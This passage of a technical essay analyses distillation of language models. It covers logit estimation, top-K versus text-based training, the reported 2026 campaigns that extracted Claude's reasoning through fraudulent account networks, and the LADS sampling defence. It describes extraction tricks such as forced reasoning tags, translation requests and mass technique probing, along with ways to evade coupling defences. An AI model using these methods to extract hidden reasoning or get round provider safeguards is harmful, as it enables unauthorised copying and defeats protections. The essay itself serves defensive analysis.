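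A real vocabulary makes the unnormalised case much worse. Nie and colleagues used Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model with a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens, and averaged over 3,200 prompts.

| Scores returned | Average $U_K$, normaliser unknown |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.984 |
| 10 | 0.970 |
| 20 | 0.908 |
| 50 | 0.858 |
| 100 | 0.809 |

Even if the 20th token has only a hundred-thousandth of the visible tokens' total weight, 151,916 hidden tokens at that limit would together have about 1.5 times the weight of the visible ones. With normalised scores, the hidden probability at K = 20 averages 0.176, which is the relevant figure for OpenAI's API because it returns log-probabilities.

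Nie and colleagues also derive a lower limit on the KL divergence that a user can guarantee. The user has to decide how much probability to reserve for the hidden tokens. Reserving too little increases the divergence if those tokens turn out to be common, as does reserving too much if they turn out to be rare. When $U_K$ is 0.5, reserving 20% gives a KL divergence of 0.223 in both extreme cases. At K = 20 with the normaliser unknown, the average limit is 0.538, and the true worst case may be higher.

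Knowing which model the teacher was fine-tuned from can narrow the range. If fine-tuning raised no hidden logit by more than 1, the average $U_{20}$ falls to 0.492. But heavy fine-tuning breaks such assumptions. At 21% of the positions Nie and colleagues checked, it raised at least one hidden logit by more than 5.

### Mathematics from 2,000 solutions

Nie and colleagues then tested whether this uncertainty stops a student from learning a skill. To make the teacher, they fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, which raised its accuracy from 4.0% to 44.6%. The student started as the original Qwen3-0.6B, and the researchers measured the share of the 40.6-point gain it recovered. In the table, "Questions" means the student saw the teacher's scores at positions in the text of GSM8K problems, without any solutions from the teacher. WikiText is a collection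 of Wikipedia articles.

| What the student learned from | Text used | KL from teacher | GSM8K accuracy | Share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text alone, no teacher | WikiText | 1.037 | 7.4% | 8.4% |
| top-K scores, matched directly | WikiText | 1.183 | 15.3% | 27.8% |
| top-K scores, matched as changes from the original model | WikiText | 0.414 | 6.9% | 7.2% |
| full logits | WikiText | 0.032 | 10.2% | 15.3% |
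| top-K scores | questions | 0.016 | 8.8% | 11.8% |
| full logits | questions | 0.010 | 26.9% | 56.5% |
| 2,000 solutions written by the teacher | GSM8K | 0.48 | 43.0% | 96.1% |
| solutions and logits | GSM8K and WikiText | 0.39 | 45.7% | 102.6% |

The student trained on solutions recovered nearly the whole skill, although its KL divergence from the teacher was 48 times that of the student trained on full logits from the questions. All the KL figures were computed on WikiText, so they measure agreement on ordinary prose, not within mathematical solutions. They still show that a student can acquire the skill without matching the teacher's probabilities in general.

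Among the students trained on WikiText, directly matching the top-K scores produced the worst KL divergence but the best mathematics results. In a related comparison with K = 20, direct matching agreed with the teacher's most likely token 81.0% of the time, compared with 75.9% for matching changes from the original model. The mathematics test always took the top token, so getting that token right may have mattered more than accurately matching the probabilities of less likely tokens.

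The solutions were also cheap to collect. If each had 150 tokens, 2,000 of them would contain 300,000 draws, which would cost $15 at GPT-6 Astra's output price. Estimating the distributions at those 300,000 positions would take far more draws. Even if each position had only the five possible tokens of the earlier example, reducing the average total variation distance to 0.05 would take about 50 million.

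Generated answers had a smaller advantage in programming than in mathematics. Nie and colleagues repeated the experiment with short Python problems, on which fine-tuning had raised the teacher's success rate from 2% to 29%. The student recovered 46.3% of that gain when it learned from top-K scores, 44.4% from full logits and 100% from generated programs. Full logits had a large advantage over top-K scores in mathematics but not in programming, where the difference is well within the variation between training runs.

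The experiment favours the student because teacher and student have the same architecture and size and started with identical weights. The student therefore has the capacity to do what the teacher does. The shared starting point probably also explains how full logits from the questions alone could teach so much mathematics. Matching 151,936 logits at every position pulls the student's weights towards the teacher's, even if the text contains no solutions. A competitor with a different model wouldn't have that advantage. The test used only 500 questions, which leaves an uncertainty of about 2 points in accuracy, or 5 points in the share recovered.

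The comparison between scores and solutions is also uneven, because scores at positions in a question show how the teacher expects the question to continue, while a solution shows how the teacher solves it. Someone who can sample a token, add it to the prompt and request the next scores can get both a solution and the scores along it. Nie and colleagues treat that kind of access as equivalent to generation. Their result therefore shows that the student learned more from solutions than from scores on the questions, but it doesn't establish what scores along the solutions would add.

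### Scores along the same answers

Gou, Tu and colleagues (2026) made that comparison with text-adventure games in *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience*. Teacher and student were the same model, but the teacher's prompt contained records of earlier attempts. At points in those recorded games, the teacher reasoned about the situation and chose a move. One version of the student learned from the sampled tokens, and the other from the teacher's full distribution at every position along the sampled moves.

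| | Average score, six games | Average share of gain |
|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 18.5 | 0% |
| Sampled tokens | 43.1 | 84.2% |
| Full distributions | 43.4 | 82.0% |
| Teacher, with records in its prompt | 45.6 | 100% |

Training on full distributions scored higher than training on sampled tokens in one game (92.8 against 84.3) and lower in another (37.7 against 41.5). Overall there was no clear difference, so one draw per position was enough. Both versions trained for 16 passes over the data, which may have let the model trained on sampled tokens catch up even if it learned more slowly at first.

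On 749 programming tasks, the share of the gain recovered rose from 31.8% to 64.8% when Gou and colleagues generated 16 training sequences from each recorded attempt instead of 1. This increased the teacher's text from about 10 million tokens to 172 million. Averaging out sampling noise could account for part of the improvement, but the additional sequences also contained decisions that the student hadn't seen before.

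Plain fine-tuning on answers can fail when the student is much smaller than the teacher. *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B from a 30-billion-parameter teacher. The student initially averaged 15.6% on four tests, and the teacher averaged 56.5%. Fine-tuning on the teacher's answers raised the student's average by only 1.7 points. Letting the student write its own answers and using the teacher's logits to correct each token raised it by 17.2 points. A method that used four of the teacher's answers and a rubric of 4 to 12 items, without logits, raised it by 30.2 points.

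The logit method therefore worked far better than plain fine-tuning in that experiment, but a method that made better use of text outperformed both. The logit method also requires more than most APIs provide, because the teacher has to score text that the student generated. OpenAI's chat interface returns log-probabilities only for the tokens its own model generates.

Training on the student's own attempts doesn't always work either. When Gou and colleagues tried it on two games, the student recovered 9.1% and 0.4% of the gain, compared with 96.7% and 98.4% when it was trained on the teacher's moves. They suspect that the student, without the records, rarely made good moves for the teacher to reinforce. In such cases, the teacher's own text provides examples of good moves that scoring the student's text can't.

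### Why the top K biases a student

Developers who own the teacher can read every token's score, but they often keep only a few to save storage. Keeping the K most likely tokens retains as much probability as K tokens can at any one position. However, it leaves out the less likely tokens at every position, so the errors don't average out.

In the soup model, a student trained towards only the top two tokens learns to give "cold" zero probability, and its total variation distance from the teacher stays at 0.04 no matter how many positions it is trained on. A sampled token is a worse target at each position, but the errors average out over many draws. After about 130 draws, the sampled frequencies are on average closer to the teacher's probabilities than the top-two target is.

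Ghita and Desai (2026), in *Effective Teacher Support for Reasoning Distillation*, study a variant that rescales both teacher and student within the kept tokens. If $M$ and $Q$ are the total probabilities that the teacher and student give those tokens, the full KL divergence splits into

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = M\,\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{kept}}\|q_{\text{kept}}) + (1-M)\,\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{rest}}\|q_{\text{rest}}) + \mathrm{KL}(M\,\|\,Q)$$

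where the last part compares only the two totals. Training on the kept tokens reduces $\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{kept}}\|q_{\text{kept}})$ and ignores everything else. A student that gave "hot" 36.6%, "salty" 13.4% and "loud" 50% would have a loss of zero, because the ratio of "hot" to "salty" is right.

In practice, a student that is already a competent language model doesn't go that far wrong. Ghita and Desai trained Qwen3-1.7B to imitate Qwen3-4B on 906 million positions in reasoning traces and answers. The teacher's top 15 tokens held at least 99% of the probability at 93.4% of positions. Students trained on only those 15 tokens scored 47.7% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and students trained on the full vocabulary scored 47.4%. The top-15 students had a worse KL divergence over the full vocabulary, but the test always used the student's most likely token, so it was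 unlikely to reveal errors in the probabilities of unlikely tokens.

Ghita and Desai's result seems to contradict the 45-point difference between top-K scores and full logits that Nie and colleagues found on GSM8K questions. The most likely reason is that the scores came from different kinds of text. The top few tokens along a reasoning trace contain the next step, while those in the text of a question contain little about how to solve it. Ghita and Desai's result also can't show that 15 scores are enough to transfer a skill, because all their students, including those trained on the full vocabulary, did worse than the same model before distillation.

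The bias became visible in rare but essential tokens. In early runs, students trained on small sets of tokens often failed to produce the marker that ends their reasoning, so Ghita and Desai always kept the opening and closing markers in the sets for the Qwen models. A Nemotron model trained on its teacher's top 131 tokens did about as well as one trained on the full vocabulary. Models trained on only the top 13 or 26 never closed their reasoning properly, so the researchers couldn't score their answers.

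Sampling the kept tokens at random avoids the bias if each is weighted correctly. Ghita and Desai cite an earlier method whose weights make the average gradient equal the gradient from the full distribution. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) describes training a production model on sampled targets. For each position, the developers sampled 256 tokens from a vocabulary of 262,000, picking more likely tokens more often. If the target uses the frequencies of independent draws, 256 draws reduce the sampling noise at that position to a sixteenth of the noise from a single draw.

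However, the report describes a slightly different target, made by keeping the teacher's own probabilities for the sampled tokens, setting the rest to zero and rescaling. Suppose a token has a probability of 1 in 10,000. It appears in about 2.5% of sets of 256 independent draws. Its target is roughly 1 in 10,000 in those sets and zero in the rest, so its average target is about a fortieth of what it should be. Using the token's frequency instead would give a target of 1 in 256 whenever it appeared once, and the average would be correct. Someone distilling from text alone has only the frequencies, so their targets are noisier but don't have this bias.

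## Query volume across many accounts, and a sampler that couples them

Copying a skill from text and estimating probabilities by counting both take many queries. Withholding log-probabilities protects a provider only if those queries are expensive or easy to notice. In 2026, three American companies described how competitors had collected text from their models, and the companies' reports show how many queries an organised group can send.

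### The campaigns of 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude, each a prompt and its reply, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies used resellers that run large networks of accounts. One network managed more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests.

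Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, describes larger campaigns. The table combines the two reports.

| Company | Period | Exchanges | Accounts mentioned | Main targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | reported in February | over 150,000 | none | reasoning, grading answers against rubrics |
| Moonshot | reported in February | over 3.4 million | hundreds | tool use, coding, computer use, vision |
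| MiniMax | reported in February | over 13 million | none | coding agents, tool use |
| Xiaomi | 20 days, March and April | over 400,000 | over 1,500 | Claude's replies to Xiaomi users' sessions |
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | over 3,500 at the peak | reasoning on software and other long tasks |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | 5,380 in one network | replies to its own customers' requests, reasoning |
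| Zhipu | 17 days, June and July | over 3.4 million | 273 over ten days | reasoning, grading and cleaning training data |
| DeepSeek | 14 days, July | over 12.1 million | none | reasoning |

eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (2026) reports an earlier count for Alibaba of 28.8 million exchanges from almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June, citing a letter to two US senators. That period overlaps with the one in the table, so the two totals can't be added.

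Other companies have reported similar activity. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a campaign that used over 100,000 prompts to try to make Gemini write out its full reasoning in the user's language. In a February memo to a US House committee, quoted by The News, OpenAI said DeepSeek employees had written code to "obtain outputs for distillation in programmatic ways" and had hidden their traffic behind third-party routers.

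All these campaigns collected text. Neither Anthropic's reports nor Google's mention anyone estimating token probabilities, and the passages quoted from OpenAI's memo refer only to outputs. The collectors most wanted the reasoning a model writes before its answer, which providers usually summarise or hide. Alibaba made Claude write its reasoning between tags by adding a fixed instruction to each request. Another group asked Claude to translate its earlier reasoning into other languages. One company sent over 12,000 requests, each with a different extraction technique, and then used the few successful techniques on a larger scale.

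The companies usually noticed these campaigns through patterns across accounts. Anthropic found that DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent requests with coordinated timing. It used request metadata to link Moonshot's traffic to senior staff, and compared the timing of MiniMax's traffic with that company's public product plans. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release. A prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst looks suspicious only when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of accounts.

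### What the same volume could measure

The table shows what these campaigns could have measured if every exchange had sampled the same next-token distribution. The draw counts come from the earlier calculations.

| Quantity to estimate | Draws for each | With 16 million exchanges | With 151 million exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|
| distribution over five likely tokens, average total variation distance 0.05 | 170 | 94,000 | 890,000 |
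| 1% probability, to within 10% | 9,900 | 1,600 | 15,000 |
| distribution with a tail of 100,000 tokens, distance 0.01 | 13 million | 1 | 11 |
| one-in-a-million probability, to within 10% | 100 million | none | 1 |
| one-in-a-billion probability, to within 10% | 100 billion | none | none |

A volume like Alibaba's would be ample for an auditor with a few thousand questions about fairly common answers, but far too small for estimating the tails of many distributions. Even the 890,000 easy distributions in the first row cover only 890 answers of 1,000 tokens each.

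The same exchanges are much more useful as training text. 151 million replies averaging 500 tokens would contain about 75 billion draws, nearly all from different positions. The mathematics student model described earlier recovered almost all of its teacher's skill from 2,000 solutions. Even the campaign Google reported, the smallest with a published count, involved 50 times as many prompts.

With a logit bias, finding the width of a model like GPT-3.5 Turbo from text alone takes about 62 million queries using the best bias search, less than half of Alibaba's total. Recovering the model's output space takes about 1.5 billion queries, which would take about 500 days at the peak rate of Alibaba's campaign, nearly 3 million exchanges a day. Claude's API has no logit bias, so neither attack was available to these companies.

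### Limits on accounts and on prompts

Carlini and colleagues count an attack's tokens, which determine the bill, separately from its queries, which determine how long it takes under a rate limit. Some attacks finish sooner by sending more tokens in each query. Someone with many accounts can also finish sooner without sending anything extra.

At Alibaba's peak, 3,500 accounts sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day, or about one every 100 seconds per account. The 25,000 accounts in the June letter averaged only 26 exchanges a day each, and a per-account limit low enough to stop them would also stop many ordinary programmers. Estimating a token's probability by counting samples takes even fewer requests per account, since the 9,900 draws needed for a 1% probability come to less than one request each when spread over 25,000 accounts.

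A provider could instead limit how often anyone can send the same prompt. This works better against counting than against distillation. Someone estimating a distribution has to keep the prompt fixed, because rewording it changes the probabilities they are trying to measure, while a distiller can reword prompts freely and may benefit from the variety.

A limit on prompts would have to apply across accounts, or users could avoid it by opening more accounts. Carlini and colleagues object that this requires a shared record of all users' queries, which raises privacy problems. A provider could store a scrambled fingerprint and a count for each prompt instead of its text. But staff with access to the fingerprints could check whether anyone had sent a particular document, and some customers pay for an API on the understanding that the provider keeps nothing.

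A cap of 1,000 requests per prompt per day would stretch an estimate of a 1% probability to ten days. It would still allow the hourly checks with border inputs, which use each prompt 72 times a day. The cap would also need exceptions for common prompts such as "hello", which thousands of unrelated people type every day. If the provider set the cap just below the model's width to stop attacks on the last layer, anyone who reached it would learn roughly what the width was.

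Providers have concentrated on detecting groups of accounts. Anthropic looks for metadata typical of reseller networks, tries to trace the accounts to one organisation before acting, and can require users to verify their identity. Checking accounts one at a time works poorly against such groups. Diao and colleagues describe three published methods that flag unusual queries or an unusual mix of queries, and note that an attacker can escape all three by making each account look ordinary.

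### Making extraction expensive

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates that newer methods have cut the data distillers collect by around 90% to 99%. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the company's measure more precisely as the number of reasoning tokens extracted, so the collection of ordinary answers may have fallen by much less.

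*Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* ("Anthropic reports progress against distillation"; 许, 2026), a Chinese news article about the announcement, describes these methods. Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of their first attack. At the peak rate of Alibaba's campaign, an account would send only about 70 exchanges in two hours. Classifiers block attempts to extract reasoning, with a false-alarm rate below 0.1%. Anthropic tightens usage limits on accounts that keep trying, and since 24 September it has charged for requests blocked by safeguards with a false-alarm rate that low.

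Anthropic also tested the effect of hiding the reasoning. A student model trained on Claude Opus 4.8's full reasoning scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks. A student trained on summaries of the reasoning scored 71.8%, which is lower but still fairly high.

Price alone doesn't seem to deter distillers. 许 reports that Anthropic gave up meaningful revenue by refusing trillions of tokens of their traffic. At $10 per million tokens, each trillion would cost $10 million. Some distillers pay less than the listed price because they buy from resellers who use stolen cards and API keys.

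Of these measures, only the account checks would apply to someone who counts one-word answers. That person never asks for reasoning, so the classifiers have nothing to block, and 10,000 short requests are a tiny amount of traffic by comparison.

### Giving different accounts the same draws

Diao and colleagues propose Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling (LADS), a defence that doesn't require the provider to identify distillers. It changes only how the provider chooses the sampling noise, which together with the prompt determines each answer.

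The provider first sorts all possible queries into buckets by meaning, for example by converting each query to a vector and finding the nearest of several thousand fixed points. For every account, it counts the queries that fall into each bucket. The seed for a query $q$ is

$$s = f\big(b(q),\, n\big)$$

where $b(q)$ is the query's bucket, $n$ is the number of queries the account has sent in that bucket, including this one, and $f$ is a secret function that gives every pair its own seed. A secret key turns the seed into noise, and the model generates the answer as usual.

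Within one account, $n$ increases with each query in a bucket, so every query gets a new seed and the draws are independent. Each answer also follows the model's ordinary distribution, because the noise has its usual distribution. Across accounts, however, queries at the same position in a bucket always get the same noise.

Suppose 100 accounts each send the soup prompt 100 times. If the first seed gives "salty", every account receives "salty" first. The 10,000 answers contain only 100 independent draws, each repeated 100 times. The true probability of "cold" is 3.5%, and its estimate has a standard error of 1.8 percentage points instead of 0.18. In general, if K accounts each send T identical queries, together they get T independent draws instead of KT. Staggering the accounts doesn't help, because the number of different seeds in a bucket can't exceed the highest count any account reaches.

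Partial coupling is almost as damaging to counting. If ρ is the correlation between two accounts' draws at the same count, the answers are worth

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{KT}{1+(K-1)\rho}$$

independent draws. With 100 accounts and a correlation of 0.5, this is about 2T. Adding accounts can never raise it above T/ρ.

Diao and colleagues designed LADS against distillation, where the argument is less direct. They begin with a simplified case in which everyone sends the same query. Let $L$ be the student's average loss on the collected data and $\mathcal{E}$ its expected loss on new data from the teacher. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the gap for every possible student satisfies

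$$|L - \mathcal{E}| \le 2\mathfrak{R}_n + B\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

where $B$ is the largest possible loss, and $\mathfrak{R}_n$ measures how easily this type of student can fit random noise in $n$ examples. For many types of model, $\mathfrak{R}_n$ shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$. Ordinary sampling gives $n = KT$, but full coupling gives $n = T$, so the limit on the gap is $\sqrt{K}$ times larger. For 50 accounts, that is a factor of about seven.

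For varied queries, the corresponding bound uses $n = NT$, where N is the number of buckets the task touches, and includes an error that grows with the differences between queries in the same bucket. It therefore suggests a disadvantage for the distiller only when N is much smaller than K. These are upper bounds on the student's error, so they don't prove that any particular student will do badly, although Diao and colleagues point out that bounds of this form are usually tight up to a constant.

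### How much the students lost

The main experiments used a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model as the teacher. Diao and colleagues had the teacher reword each mathematics and programming training problem nine times, giving ten versions including the original. Under ordinary sampling, the teacher answered every version with independent noise. Under LADS, versions in the same bucket received the same seed with probability 0.7, to imitate imperfect sorting. If that probability applied to each version separately, the ten versions would use about four different seeds.

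| Test | Student | Before training | Independent draws | Coupled draws | Share of gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Llama-3.1-8B | 43.6% | 73.4% | 62.7% | 64% |
| GSM8K | DeepSeek-Math-7B | 23.7% | 73.2% | 60.1% | 74% |
| MATH | Llama-3.1-8B | 13.5% | 28.2% | 22.5% | 61% |
| MATH | DeepSeek-Math-7B | 6.2% | 32.7% | 27.6% | 81% |
| HumanEval | Qwen2.5-7B | 56.7% | 72.0% | 65.2% | 56% |

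On GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B gained 19.1 points instead of 29.8, and DeepSeek-Math-7B gained 36.4 instead of 49.5. (The paper's discussion gives the coupled gains as 11.2 and 35.1 points, which don't match its accuracy figures.) The programming result is weaker evidence than the GSM8K results because HumanEval has only 164 problems, and the difference of 11 problems between the two students could be chance.

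Every student kept more than half of its gain, so the defence made copying less efficient but did not prevent it. A distiller could probably recover some of the loss by collecting answers to more problems. The experiment did not include a student trained on a single answer per problem, so it does not show how much of the benefit of ten answers the coupling removed.

Differences in wording may limit how strongly LADS can couple answers. The sampler uses separate noise at each position, so two answers stay aligned only while their words line up. If a reworded question makes one answer start with an extra word, the noise used to pick a number in one answer may be used to pick a verb in the other.

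A second experiment, on image generation, varied the strength of the coupling. Diao and colleagues simulated 50 accounts with 20,000 queries each and built the noise from a shared part and an independent part:

$$\epsilon = \sqrt{\alpha}\,\epsilon_{\text{shared}} + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\,\epsilon_{\text{own}}$$

The two parts are independent normal variables, so their sum has the usual distribution whatever α is. The researchers also sent each query to its correct bucket with probability β and to a random one otherwise. The table gives the student's FID, which measures how far its images are from real ones (lower is better).

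| α and β | Student's FID |
|---|---|
| 0 | 8.50 |
| 0.7 | 9.20 |
| 0.9 | 21.09 |
| 1 | 29.8 |

With a coupling of 0.7, the student was hardly worse than with independent noise. Most of the damage came between 0.7 and 1, so the defence needs strong coupling and accurate sorting. With full coupling, the student's loss was 0.130 on its training images and 0.848 on new ones, because it had so few different examples that it memorised them.

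### Ways around the coupling

A single account still gets independent draws under LADS. At about 860 requests a day, the peak rate of Alibaba's campaign, it would collect the 9,900 draws needed to estimate a 1% probability in 12 days. A one-in-a-million probability would take more than 300 years. LADS therefore makes time the main constraint on distillers and anyone else who estimates probabilities by counting samples, and the provider can then use ordinary limits on each account.

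A distiller can also get more distinct seeds by giving each account its own bucket. Suppose 50 accounts each send 1,000 queries. If each account spreads its queries evenly over 50 buckets, it reaches a count of 20 in every bucket, so the campaign uses only 1,000 different seeds. If each account instead keeps to its own bucket, the same 50,000 queries use 50,000 different seeds. Diao and colleagues acknowledge this strategy and say that working out the secret buckets would be difficult. But a rough division by subject might be enough, though an account that asks about only one kind of geometry problem is easier to notice.

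Varied queries weaken the coupling even when a distiller isn't trying to evade it. A distiller who wants a model's general abilities sends queries that fall into many buckets, and few accounts reach the same count in the same bucket with similar queries. Distillers can also reword a query to move it to another bucket. Someone who counts draws can't reword the query without changing the distribution they want to measure, so LADS is a stronger defence against counting than against the distillation it was designed for. LADS doesn't affect a bias search at temperature 0, which uses no noise.

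Coupling can even help an auditor who compares two versions of a prompt, as in the earlier loan example, because the comparison needs far fewer samples when both versions share the same noise. The auditor could send one version from each of two accounts. If both prompts fell into the same bucket and the service used Gumbel noise, LADS would provide the shared noise even if the service had no seed setting.

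Researchers who don't know about the coupling would underestimate their sampling error. Suppose they send a question 200 times from each of 50 accounts, and the model answers "yes" half the time. They would report a standard error of 0.5 percentage points, based on 10,000 draws. With full coupling, only 200 of those draws are independent, and the standard error is 3.5 points. Diao and colleagues name large academic evaluations as the main legitimate use that would suffer, and recommend that providers offer approved researchers access without the coupling.

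Ordinary users would notice nothing in their own accounts, but their answers would no longer be independent of each other. If a model gives a dangerous answer to some question 1% of the time, about one in a hundred people who ask will get it under independent sampling. With full coupling, everyone who asks that question first in its bucket gets the same answer, so there is a 1% chance that they all get the dangerous one.
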